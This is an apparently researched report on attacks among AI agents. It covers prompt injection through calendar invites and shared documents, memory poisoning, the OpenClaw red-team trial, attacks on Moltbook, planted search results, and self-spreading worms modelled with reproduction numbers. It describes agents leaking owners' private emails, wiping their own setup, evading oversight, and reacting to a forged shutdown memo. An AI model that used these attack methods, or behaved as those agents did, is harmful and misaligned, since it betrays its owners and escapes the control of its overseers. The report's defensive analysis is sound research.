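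Treating every message as a possible attack can make agents worse at their work. One defence against hidden messages is to reword everything agents send each other. Schroeder de Witt reports a test of this on a team of agents that wrote small computer programs. The team fully succeeded in 15 of 50 attempts with the original messages, 4 with simple rewording, and 3 with rewording that took the context into account. Some of the hidden channels survived the rewording.

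### Agreement without a trusted counter

In the vote among five agents, a trusted counter tallied the answers. Without one, the agents have to tell each other how they voted, and a hostile agent can say "yes" to one and "no" to another. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which gave Byzantine faults their name, describes this problem through a story. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who can tell each other what they received. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

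Three participants cannot achieve this if one may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports being told to retreat. If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. But the first lieutenant would hear the same things if the commander were the traitor and had given them different orders, so he would have to attack then too. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant would have to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants would act differently.

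Agreement without signatures needs at least 3*m* + 1 participants to tolerate *m* traitors, so five agents can cope with one traitor but not two. Yang and colleagues give the example of seven agents with three traitors, where the classical guarantee does not apply.

The result rests on assumptions that an open ecosystem may not meet:

- Every message arrives unaltered, and the recipient knows who sent it.
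- A participant can tell when an expected message is missing, which in practice requires a time limit.
- Everyone can send messages directly to everyone else.
- The participants are known in advance, and the loyal ones follow the procedure exactly.

If participants sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, agreement is possible with any number of traitors. Lieutenants can prove that a commander is a traitor by comparing conflicting orders he signed. But someone has to establish which signature belongs to whom, and a hijacked agent can still sign messages with its key.

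Even when all the assumptions hold, a Byzantine agreement procedure guarantees only that honest participants agree, not that they are right. With one permanent liar among the five voters, the procedure could give every honest agent the same list of five answers. The majority on that list would still be wrong in the 5.2% of cases where at least two of the four honest agents err.

### Ways of sorting the threats

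Computer scientists worried about hostile agents well before language models. In the 1990s, a mobile agent was a program that could suspend itself on one computer, move to another and resume its work there. In *Mobile Agent Security*, a report for NIST, Jansen and Karygiannis (1999) distinguished four kinds of attack: by an agent on its host platform, by the platform on an agent, by one agent on another, and by outside parties on the agent system. NIST regarded security as one of the main obstacles to the adoption of mobile agents. It withdrew the report in 2018, noting that technology had become much more complex.

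The four directions still work as a checklist. For example, the agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue harmed a platform, and a social site that altered its users' posts would be a platform attacking agents. But more of the danger is now in the text that agents send. The host of a mobile agent ran its code and could therefore read or change it, whereas today's agents mostly stay on a machine that their owner or provider controls. The older scheme also assumes that each attack has an identifiable attacker and target, so it fits poorly when agents that are harmless alone cause harm in combination.

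Several newer, competing schemes are meant to fill this gap. STRIDE, a general method from Microsoft, is the oldest of the four in the table. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) proposed MAESTRO as an extension of methods like STRIDE for AI agents.

| Scheme | Sorts threats by | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Effect | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
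| MAESTRO | Part of the system | Seven layers, from the underlying model up to the agent ecosystem, plus threats that cross layers |
| Schroeder de Witt, as revised in April 2026 | Kind of multi-agent threat | Ten classes, such as collusion, swarm attacks and cascades, and eight ways in which attacks vary, such as how detectable or reversible they are |
| Yang and colleagues | Path of the attack | Four attacker positions, six points where influence passes on, seven kinds of system failure and eight recurring paths |

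The three schemes classify the same attack differently. Suppose one agent reads a malicious web page and passes its contents to a second, which tells a third to send an email that the attacker wants sent. Under STRIDE, this is an elevation of privilege, because the attacker has gained the power to send mail. That classification is correct, but it doesn't show where to stop the attack. Under MAESTRO, it would probably be tool misuse in the ecosystem layer. Under Schroeder de Witt's scheme, it would be a multi-step attack in which no single action is suspicious enough to trigger a defence.

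Yang and colleagues trace cases like this step by step. An attacker outside the system gets content into it, trusted agents relay that content, and an agent with special access acts on it. They call the result a transitive authorization failure, in which permission given for one purpose ends up serving another. This is probably the most useful description for a defender, since each step is a place to intervene, but it works best for attacks that people have already studied. Schroeder de Witt deliberately includes threats that agents make possible but that few people have seen in practice, which gives earlier warning but rests on weaker evidence.

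Huang criticises STRIDE for not explicitly considering how multiple agents interact. He is promoting his own replacement, MAESTRO, which differs from STRIDE less than this criticism suggests. MAESTRO lists denial of service separately in four of its seven layers, so it partly applies STRIDE's categories in more places. Huang also names secret collusion between agents as a gap in the older methods, but his own lists of threats for the seven layers omit it.

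A list of threats does not show which ones researchers have tested. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that carried out attacks and published their materials. These 22 concentrated on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents. They gave less coverage to complex multi-agent threats, though the reviewers caution that this describes their selection rather than all research.

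### Does securing each agent secure the group?

Schroeder de Witt calls security in multi-agent systems "non-compositional", meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. If this is right, a platform could test every agent it admits and still have no assurance that they will be safe together.

At present, owners and developers mostly check agents one at a time. Anderson looked at system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. Apart from some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, he found only one evaluation with several agents, a simulated competition between businesses that run vending machines.

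*Some harms require several capabilities at once.* In Willison's lethal trifecta, data theft requires access to private data, exposure to malicious content and a way to send data out. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records but not contact anyone outside the company, while another can send email but has no private data. Neither can leak the records alone, but they can if they are connected. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal proof. Its smallest case has two capabilities that are harmless separately and a forbidden third that requires both. An analyst who draws arrows from each capability to the next will miss this case, because neither harmless capability leads to the forbidden one by itself.

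An attacker can combine one agent's skill with another's willingness to comply, as well as combining their permissions. In a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues, which Schroeder de Witt describes, an attacker split hacking tasks between Claude 3 Opus, which was skilled but tended to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbroken version of Llama 2, which was less capable but willing. Together they produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while each alone did so in under 3%. The models are now old, and one attacker directed both, so the study doesn't show what happens when agents with different owners meet by chance.

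Testing agents singly cannot reliably separate safe groups from unsafe ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) supports this with a mathematical construction of two families of numbered agents. Every agent is safe alone, on every input, and a pair with one agent from each family is unsafe only if their numbers match. For any matching pair, a rule that approves agents one by one must either approve both, which is dangerous, or reject an agent that would have been harmless with every other partner.

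A group of agents can therefore be unsafe even when each agent has been approved, though it need not be, and restrictions on single agents can still help. The company in the example could forbid its record-reading agent to give private data to any other agent. This would close the leak whatever the partner's abilities, but it would also prevent legitimate cooperation. *Safety is Non-Compositional* makes the stronger claim that better design of the components cannot fix the failure. That holds only if "safe" means just that an agent cannot do the forbidden thing alone. A stricter standard for each agent can protect the group, but it makes the agents less useful.

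The same conclusion also follows without any forbidden combination. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) starts from game theory, where participants who each do the best for themselves can all end up worse off, as in an arms race. An agent that serves its owner perfectly may thus contribute to a bad result for everyone, including its owner.

Groups can fail even when their members all want the same thing. In another Anthropic experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. The agents either withheld their private facts or failed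 to persuade the others. Although this was a failure of judgement rather than security, it presents defenders with a trade-off, because agents that listen more readily to a lone dissenter would do better on this task but would also be easier for a lone liar to fool.

### The objection from ordinary flaws

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that it explains much real damage. The cause may instead be a leaked key, unnecessary access, or a known weakness that nobody fixed. In Irregular's simulated company, for example, an agent got into the internal wiki through a flaw in the wiki's software. If that flaw had been fixed, the agent could not have got in that way, even under pressure from the lead agent. On this view, owners should get basic security right before they worry about the mathematics of groups.

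The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is reasonable evidence that a group can make bad behaviour worse, but poor evidence that safe agents become unsafe together. Anderson cites it as a case where safety failed to carry over from individuals to the group, which gives the sceptic some support. In their reasoning, the agents cited what their peers were doing as grounds to continue. But Anderson also notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring for the evaluations involved and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. He thinks the agents would probably have found their shared message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

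His other main example is stronger. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out. No ordinary flaw in any one copy explains the result, since each was given only an innocent part of the plan. But one group directed all the copies, so this example also doesn't show what happens when agents with independent owners meet.

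Yang and colleagues propose a better way to settle such disputes, which is to check whether the failure remains without the interaction. If the failure is just as bad with a single agent, the group inherited it. If it is milder, interaction made it worse, and if it disappears, the combination caused it. Some failures, such as collusion, need more than one agent, so to study them researchers have to keep the group and change how its members are connected.

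Few studies have compared a group of agents with a single agent or varied the relation between the agents. In an audit of 44 works, 21 examined failures that a group might inherit or amplify, but only 6 of those compared the group with a single agent. Of the 36 works on effects that have no meaningful single-agent version, 12 varied the relation between the agents. Some works fall into both sets. The sceptic could therefore be right about many published attacks, because nobody has run these comparisons on them. One exception is a study of malicious prompts split into fragments, which isolated the effect of combining the fragments by testing them separately and together.

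The objection is weaker for excess access. In the customer records example, each agent has only the access its own task requires, so an auditor who examined them separately would find no permission to remove. The danger is visible only in the connection between them. Limiting which data may pass from one agent to the other is an ordinary remedy. Familiar tools can fix many of these problems, as the sceptic says, but someone has to apply them to the whole path the data takes.

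Owners with little time should still start with leaked keys and needless permissions, which help an attacker whether or not other agents are present. If one agent reads records and another can send data, a company that runs both can then inspect the link between them. If the agents belong to different companies, the owner of the one that reads the records may have no way of knowing what the other can send, or to whom.

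## Attacks through messages and shared content

An agent can attack another agent just by putting text where the target will read it, such as in an inbox, a forum thread or a search result. The attacker doesn't need a password or a flaw in the target's software.

### From a message to an action

Suppose an assistant manages a small firm's calendar and invoices. A hostile agent sends it a meeting invitation with a note in the description, claiming that a customer's accounts office has moved and that invoices should go to a new address. The attack can then unfold like this:

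1. The assistant checks the calendar, and its software adds the note to the model's input, next to the owner's instructions.
2. The model treats the note as an instruction or as a credible piece of news. If it does neither, the attack fails.
3. The model requests a tool, for example to resend this month's invoices, and the software runs it with the owner's permissions.
4. The assistant saves the new address in its memory file.
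5. Some weeks later, the owner asks for another invoice to go out. The software loads the memory, and the invoice goes to the attacker.

The third step is optional. If the note goes only into memory, nothing suspicious happens on the day it arrives. By the time the invoice goes out, the false address is stored alongside facts the assistant learned from its owner.

*After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a benchmark for delayed attacks, sorts attacks by how the planted text leads to harm. An "instant" attack acts in the same turn. An "autonomous" one gets into the agent's list of scheduled tasks and runs at the next heartbeat, without anyone asking. A "latent" one stays in long-term memory until the owner asks for something on a related topic. The attacker can place text only once and cannot open the memory or schedule files, so any later harm depends on what the agent itself writes there.

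Undefended agents seem to save such text almost indiscriminately. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) covers 16 scenarios in which the attacker's text arrived in an email or a calendar invitation. The testers ran each scenario five times, on agents whose memories already held records of an ordinary five-day working week. On average, the agents stored the text in 98% of cases, and the attack later took effect in about 60%. The second figure depends on the testers choosing a later request that could trigger the attack, whereas a real attacker can't count on the owner to make one.

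Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, counted an attack as successful only if a single email planted a false memory, stayed out of the agent's reply to its owner and changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. Attacks met all three conditions in 87.5% of test cases on one system and 71.4% on another.

### Commands and plausible requests

The second step can go wrong in two ways. An injected command imitates a message with authority, such as a system message or an order from the owner. Social engineering, a term borrowed from attacks on people, gives the target a plausible reason to help, such as a deadline, a lost email or a rule that everyone else supposedly follows.

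The two overlap in language models, because an assistant that does what a polite stranger asks has also followed an instruction from someone without authority over it. But they are different problems for a defender. A filter can look for a fake administrator command in a calendar invitation, because such commands don't belong there. A stranger's request for a list of yesterday's emails could be worded exactly like one from the owner, so only the sender's identity makes it illegitimate.

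### Six agents and twenty researchers

The OpenClaw trial by Shapira and colleagues included both kinds of attack. They ran six agents, each on its own virtual machine. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, and each was on one of two servers on Discord, a chat service. They could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights. The twenty researchers could attack them in any way they liked.

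People with no connection to the owner asked Doug and Mira to list folders, transfer files and look things up online, and the agents complied with most requests, even those with no evident purpose. They refused obviously suspicious requests, such as handing over their configuration files, but their caution was inconsistent. Doug declined to arrange a meeting between a stranger and its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

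One researcher got far more information out of Ash by working up to his request in stages. He rejected every remedy Ash offered for some lost emails, then accused it of a breach of privacy, for which Ash apologised. He said time was running out and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day, in a format he specified. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents as well, Ash sent the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

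Jarvis, an AI agent, refused a direct request for its owner's Social Security number, but later disclosed it when asked for the emails that contained it. The researchers had given the agent a fictional owner whose mailbox held the number, a bank account number and medical details. An outsider claimed to be working on an urgent project with the owner's knowledge, and asked first for a list of recent emails and then for their contents. Jarvis sent the contents, including the Social Security number. When the outsider asked it to check that nothing was missing, the list grew from 6 emails to 18 conversations.

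A complaint, especially a justified one, could pressure an agent as effectively as a deadline. The agent Ash had published researchers' names without their consent, and one of them demanded amends. Ash removed the names from its memory files and showed what it had removed, but the researcher called every remedy inadequate and asked for more. Ash refused to delete its whole memory file but agreed to leave the server. Its owner ended the episode with one message telling it to stay. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness and responsiveness to distress made this attack possible.

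Ash also damaged its own email setup at an outsider's request. A researcher had emailed it a secret and wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it reset its entire local email account after she confirmed twice. The owner had to reinstall it, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

In these cases, the harm followed soon after the request. The longest-lasting attack used a document outside the agent. A researcher suggested to Ash that they write a "constitution" for the Discord server together. The text was on a web page that the researcher could edit at any time, and Ash saved the link in its memory. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules. The rules for "Agents' Security Test Day" told Ash to make other agents shut down, and Ash sent Flux a manipulative email to try to do this. When the researcher added a table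 of banned members, Ash removed those people from the server. Ash also shared the link with Jarvis without being asked, a first step towards an attack that spreads by itself.

Ash was persuaded to accept a document while it was still harmless, and the dangerous rules appeared in it afterwards, so a check on the day Ash saved the link would have found nothing wrong. The attack did need some help from the researcher, who reminded Ash to look up what day it was in the constitution.

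Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", meaning a coherent account of whom the agent serves, who else it affects and what it owes to each. Without one, they argue, agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. This explanation fits the cases well, but it is an interpretation, and the trial did not compare agents with and without such a model.

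### What the agents refused

Ash was also the most consistent agent at resisting injected commands. A researcher asked it to publish a fake system update on Moltbook that contained encoded instructions for any agent that read it. Ash decoded the text, identified it as an attempt to steal data and refused. The researcher tried again with instructions inside an image, fake configuration commands and fake administrator tags. Ash rejected more than 14 variations and noted that the fake tags did not grant any authority.

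The same agent that refused a series of disguised commands followed the rules of an invented holiday. This suggests that such models find it harder to recognise an attack framed as a plausible social rule than one hidden by a technical disguise. However, the evidence comes from a single agent, and different researchers, some more patient than others, made the attempts.

Other refusals were partial too. After Jarvis had disclosed the emails, the same outsider claimed that a bank account number in one of them was wrong and asked Jarvis to correct the stored record. Jarvis could have reached the files, but it refused to bypass the email program, even after further argument, so the owner's records stayed intact. In another case, an agent refused to forge the sender of an email, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise on her own account.

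Agents sometimes warned each other. A researcher had separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug read Mira's and pointed out that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them, starting with a legitimate conversation and then moving on to the file system. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests and asked the owner how cautious to be. The two agents had the same owner and a channel they could both trust, which made this easier than it would be in an open ecosystem, where warnings, like other messages, come from unknown senders.

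Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that these attacks are possible, and the cases do show that. They did not try to estimate failure rates or document every failed attempt. Several researchers tried impersonating the owner and failed before someone found a version that worked. Many of the cases also involve the same agent, Ash. The project page of Bau Lab (2026), the group behind the trial, lists Ash in 8 of the 16 cases, and the incident with the 124 emails brings the total to at least nine.

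### Attacks on Moltbook

Researchers can observe such attacks outside the laboratory on Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities, except that people have to act through an agent. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied a public archive of nine days around the launch, in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments.

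Zhang and colleagues used pattern matching to search posts and comments for wording typical of seven kinds of attack. They found 15,915 instances, or about 3.3% of all posts and comments. Of these, 61.5% were "API injection", for which the paper gives no example. Social engineering made up 31.9% and prompt injection 3.7%. They conclude that the most effective attacks on the site were social rather than technical.

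The count depends heavily on how the classifier defines each category. A share of 3.7% is about 590 instances of prompt injection. A second scan in the same paper, which looked for leaked secrets and suspicious phrases, found almost nine times as many "agent manipulation attempts" (5,105), including phrases like "ignore previous instructions". The paper's example of prompt injection is also odd, because it is a post that describes a bug in Moltbook's voting system and openly offers working exploit code for any agent to run. The paper's main example of social engineering is a post that urges agents to break free from human control, which has little in common with the patient questioning that got emails out of Jarvis.

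The measure of effectiveness is weaker still, because it is based on engagement rather than harm. Posts that the program flagged as attacks averaged a score of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts. If the flagged average includes the four highest-scoring posts, all of which Zhang and colleagues class as social engineering, those four must account for more than half of the flagged posts' combined score. The top post had 730,718 points, about 27 for every agent in the archive, so agents voting once each cannot have produced its score. The voting bug, which a program could exploit by sending 50 votes at the same moment, is a more likely explanation than mass persuasion.

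Replies are somewhat more informative. Zhang and colleagues found that 7.5% of responses to attack posts warned about or reported them, 4.9% were compliant, and 17.0% discussed them as interesting philosophy. The 4.9% figure is the closest thing to a success rate for Moltbook, but it measures what agents wrote rather than what they did. An agent can announce that it is breaking free and then continue its normal tasks, or follow a hidden instruction without ever posting a reply.

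*Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild*, a report by the security company Zenity Labs, describes a scheme that combined bait with malicious instructions. One agent posted that its human abused it and that it was sharing his cryptocurrency key in revenge. The post gave other agents a reason to look at the account's other threads, which contained injected instructions for building a tool that would transfer funds without asking for confirmation. The scheme would endanger only agents with access to a wallet. Some agents spotted the trap and warned others in the comments. Zenity Labs did not verify whether anyone lost money, and could not tell whether a person or an agent had devised the scheme.

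Posts about machine consciousness also attracted many agents. Zenity Labs points to OpenClaw's default persona file, which includes the line "You're becoming someone." If that line is the cause, attackers benefit from text that every agent using the default file receives, and owners could remove the weakness by editing the file.

Nobody knows how much of the activity on Moltbook was directed by people. Zhang and colleagues found that posting rose and fell with the working day in North America and Europe, and infer that owners ran most agents interactively. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because OpenClaw can run on an owner's laptop, and even an autonomous agent would stop posting when the owner closed the laptop for the night. They also found signs of coordination, such as numbered names, identical posts or activity at the same times, in 3,734 agents (13.7%). In the largest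 such operation, the same piece of cryptocurrency code was posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names. One person could have done that with a script and no language model.

A malicious post is equally dangerous to the agent reading it whether a person or another agent wrote it, but authorship matters for predicting the threat. If people wrote most of the attacks, Moltbook is mainly evidence that people have found a new audience for old scams, and provides little evidence about whether agents will start attacking each other on their own.

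### An attack that stayed in memory

The Moltbook archive doesn't show what happens inside an agent after it reads a malicious message. An experiment by the American start-up Emergence AI provides some evidence. According to a summary in Inc. Russia, the company built eight simulated cities with ten agents each. In seven cities, all ten agents ran on the same model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth mixed several models. The agents earned a digital currency, voted on laws, built tools and kept memories of past events. Most cities ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. The city on Grok 4.3 ended on its fourth day, when all its agents had run out of energy.

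Emergence AI attacked the remaining cities in three waves between the fourth and seventh days. In the first wave, an unknown sender messaged the agents a link to a malicious page. In the second, a similar message appeared to come from another resident. In the third, the message itself contained the malicious instructions, so the agents did not have to open anything.

In all seven cities, agents recognised the threat and warned the others. Even so, some continued to interact with the malicious content, and several saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended.

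This is the delayed attack from the start of this section, except that the agents had access to a correct warning, which did not prevent the harm. One plausible explanation is that the warning and the address were stored separately in memory, so an agent could later retrieve the address without the reason to avoid it. The summary does not establish this, and other explanations are possible, such as that the agent was investigating the link. The result does mean that a test that only measures whether an agent can identify an attack will overstate how safe the agent is.

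On the tenth day, every agent saw a forged memo from the city's administrator, claiming that people were preparing a law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. The memo contained no link and no command. No city checked the claim before its agents began to act on it. The Gemini city passed an act to preserve its heritage within 78 minutes, and over the next five days it adopted several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished the central bank. Some agents in the DeepSeek city investigated the memo and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to correct it publicly.

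In a Bloomberg report on the same study, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) adds that agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a fellow agent. Barkley counts seven worlds, perhaps leaving out the mixed one. Both accounts rely on the company's description of its own experiment. Each model also had only one city to itself, so the differences between the Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude cities may be due as much to chance as to the models, since a law that passes early in one city can shape everything its agents do afterwards.

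### Attacks placed in the environment

The forged memo worked by giving agents a false picture of their situation. An attacker can do the same without sending a message, by changing what the target finds when it searches. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, using a program that sat between agents and their tools and altered the results. They ran five agents about 11,000 times in all.

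In the first set of tests, the agents used ten retrieved passages to judge whether claims were true. Without interference, 7.9% of their verdicts were wrong. The error rate rose to 40.2% when one of the ten passages was false and to 55.8% when three were. Raising the number to five made little further difference. An attacker who wants to mislead an agent therefore doesn't need to dominate the search results.

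Unexpectedly, false passages written in the plain style of a news agency misled agents most often, in 54.8% of verdicts, compared with 42.4% for formal text full of citations and 36.9% for hedged rumours. This makes detection harder, because the most effective passages also looked the most ordinary.

In the second set of tests, the researchers added invented papers to a real citation network and made them cite each other in a circle. An agent following references could loop until it ran out of permitted steps, without having to believe anything false. GPT-4o entered such a loop in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Llama 3's rate was only 5.6% because it rarely followed references. It did so properly in just eight runs, and entered a loop in seven of them.

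Zhan and colleagues conclude that resistance to false content and resistance to traps are independent, and that agents strong in one are often weak in the other. Their figures give this little support. Among the agents other than Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. Five agents are too few to establish a pattern in either direction.

All five models date from 2024, so these rates describe older systems. Newer models may be harder to mislead, as Mythos 5 was in Anthropic's experiment with lying scouts, but the underlying problem remains. Developers connect agents to search tools so that the agents rely on outside evidence instead of inventing answers, and this reliance lets anyone who can plant evidence influence them. An agent could avoid this attack by distrusting everything it found, but it would then be useless for research.

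### Why there is no success rate

Measuring how common successful attacks are requires knowing how many agents read an attacker's text and how many of them did harm as a result. The Moltbook archive contains the text, but it does not record which agents read a post without replying or what they did on their owners' machines afterwards. The laboratory tests have both numbers, but the testers decided what the agents would read, what access they had and usually how well they were protected. The 98% storage rate applies to undefended agents that received an attack every time, whereas an ordinary agent might go for months without receiving one.

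Missing cases could make an estimate too low or too high. A theft through a poisoned memory may look to the owner like an honest mistake, so nobody reports it. But researchers and security companies have more reason to publish an attack that worked than one that an agent ignored.

Even a low success rate would not be very reassuring, because an attacker on a shared platform can reach many targets with the same text. On Moltbook's busiest day in the archive, 10,037 agents were active. If all of them had read a malicious post that worked on one agent in a thousand, the attacker would have gained control of about ten.

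## How an attack spreads from agent to agent

A malicious post can normally harm only the agents that read it. If it also makes the agents it takes over republish it, their readers become targets too, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything more. This is a self-spreading attack. Computer programs that spread in a similar way are called worms. The message usually also contains a second instruction that does the damage, such as one to install some software.

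### Copying, memory and imitation

The simplest way for an attack to spread is for the agent to copy the malicious text into something that others will read. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes how Håkon Måløy demonstrated this in Microsoft Copilot for Word. The attacker hides instructions in a document as tiny white text on a white background. When someone uses the document as a source, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new file, which can then infect the next one. The attack depends on people reusing documents. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, but two attempts to fix it failed, and Måløy published his findings after 144 days without a fix.

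Memory can keep an agent infected across sessions, which gives it more time to infect others. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether a single agent with a harmful goal would pass that goal on to its own later sessions. Every model did so in at least some scenarios, for a total of 164 of the 200 combinations of model and scenario. When the agents started with only a set of values or a persona and had to work out their own goal, the rate of misaligned actions averaged 18%, ranging from 4% for Mistral Medium to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

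An attack can spread by imitation, without any instruction. An agent sees others doing something and takes that as a reason to join in, as some of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. When an attack spreads this way, there may be no malicious text for a defender to find and delete.

Anderson distinguishes spread between agents from situations where many agents read the same harmful text, as in the shared code repository. If those agents are not infecting each other, removing the text stops new infections.

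### When an outbreak grows

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new cases that each case causes while almost everyone else is still healthy. For agents, it can be written as:

*R* = contacts per day × chance that a contact succeeds × days until clean-up

Suppose 20 other agents read an infected agent's posts each day, the attack works on 10% of them, and the owner cleans up the infected agent after one day. *R* is then 20 × 0.1 × 1 = 2, so the number of new cases doubles each day and passes 1,000 on the tenth day. If the attack works on only 4% of readers, *R* is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out after reaching five agents on average, including the first.

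An imperfect defence can therefore stop an outbreak. In this example, it only has to keep the success rate below 5%. But that threshold depends on the other two numbers. If owners take two days to clean up, a success rate of 4% gives an *R* of 1.6, and the attack grows.

*R* is an average, so luck matters at the start. Even when *R* is 2, the first agent infects nobody in about 12% of cases (0.9²⁰). Growth slows later because more contacts are with agents that are already infected.

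Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, expressed the same idea as an equation. Their agents chat in random pairs, round after round. One agent in each pair asks a question and the other answers, and only the one asking can infect the other. If *c* is the share of agents carrying the infection, *β* the chance that an infected questioner infects a healthy partner, and *γ* the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, then:

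d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*

The first term represents new infections. A pair has an infected questioner and a healthy partner with probability *c*(1 − *c*), and we divide by two because there are half as many pairs as agents. The second term represents recoveries. The infection dies out if *β* ≤ 2*γ*. Otherwise, the infected share settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*, however small it was at the start.

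This is the same threshold as *R* = 1. An infected agent asks the question in half of the rounds, succeeds with probability *β*, and stays infected for 1/*γ* rounds on average, so *R* is *β*/(2*γ*). With *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.1, for example, *R* is 4 and the share of infected agents settles at 75%.

A large population gives little protection, because the time needed to infect it grows only with the logarithm of its size. If every attempt succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

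### The worms of 2024

Gu and colleagues also simulated up to a million agents, all running on LLaVA-1.5, a model that can read images. The attack was a single image, optimised so that agents would select it from their stored pictures and then behave harmfully. It infected almost all the agents after 27 to 31 rounds. The simulation favoured the attacker more than most real networks would, because every agent used the same model, could meet any other agent, and automatically stored each image it received. An agent recovered only when newer pictures displaced the malicious one from its storage.

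Morris II, a prototype that Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi named after the Morris worm of 1988, attacked email assistants running on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA. The assistants stored incoming mail and looked up relevant messages when they drafted a reply. If an assistant looked up a malicious email, that email could cause the model to copy it into the reply, and the recipient's assistant would then store the copy.

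"Prompt Infection", by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, tested self-copying instructions in teams of agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4o ignored 66% of the attempts and GPT-3.5 Turbo ignored 9%. Once infected, however, GPT-4o carried out the attack more precisely than GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the mechanism still works in some settings. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding weaknesses, had found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw this only in simulated environments and plans to train future models against it.

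### Persuading agents to pass it on

In the 2024 attacks, the software did much of the copying because it stored whatever it received. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack can spread when agents have to be persuaded. They use "mind virus" to mean an idea or goal that agents adopt and pass on through ordinary messages. They had the language model Kimi K2.5 write such messages and revise the most successful ones over several generations.

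In the first set of tests, six coding agents worked on a shared project, and one was infected from the start and could only send direct messages. Enthusiasm for whale conservation spread easily. The idea that AI should dominate humans also spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. There was little spread when the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to infect the rest.

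The second set was closer to an open ecosystem. Agents modelled on OpenClaw met in pairs, talked for ten turns each, and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Four of the messages asked for an action, ranging from creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. All four kept spreading from pair to pair at a fairly steady rate.

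An agent that saved the message in its persona file, which is always part of the model's input, infected its next partner in 55% of meetings. The rate was only 17% when the message was in another file, mostly because the agent never brought the subject up. At 55%, an outbreak grows once each infected agent meets two others.

A short paragraph in the persona file warning about self-spreading ideas was enough to stop all four messages. The researchers then tried to evolve messages that would get past the warning, but after 15 generations and more than 150 versions, none had spread beyond the first agent it reached.

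Agents were also more suspicious when told they were on a social network. On a local copy of Moltbook, where a message had to compete with unrelated posts, the same method produced no messages that kept spreading. The only moderate success there was a hybrid attack on Gemini 3 Flash, in which an installation script directly overwrote the agent's persona file.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat. Their evidence supports this for the attacks they tried. But they tested whether messages could evolve to overcome the warning only on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they did not use known jailbreaks, which might have made agents ignore it. Without the warning, newer or more capable models are not necessarily safe. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the action messages even when they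 were in its own persona file.

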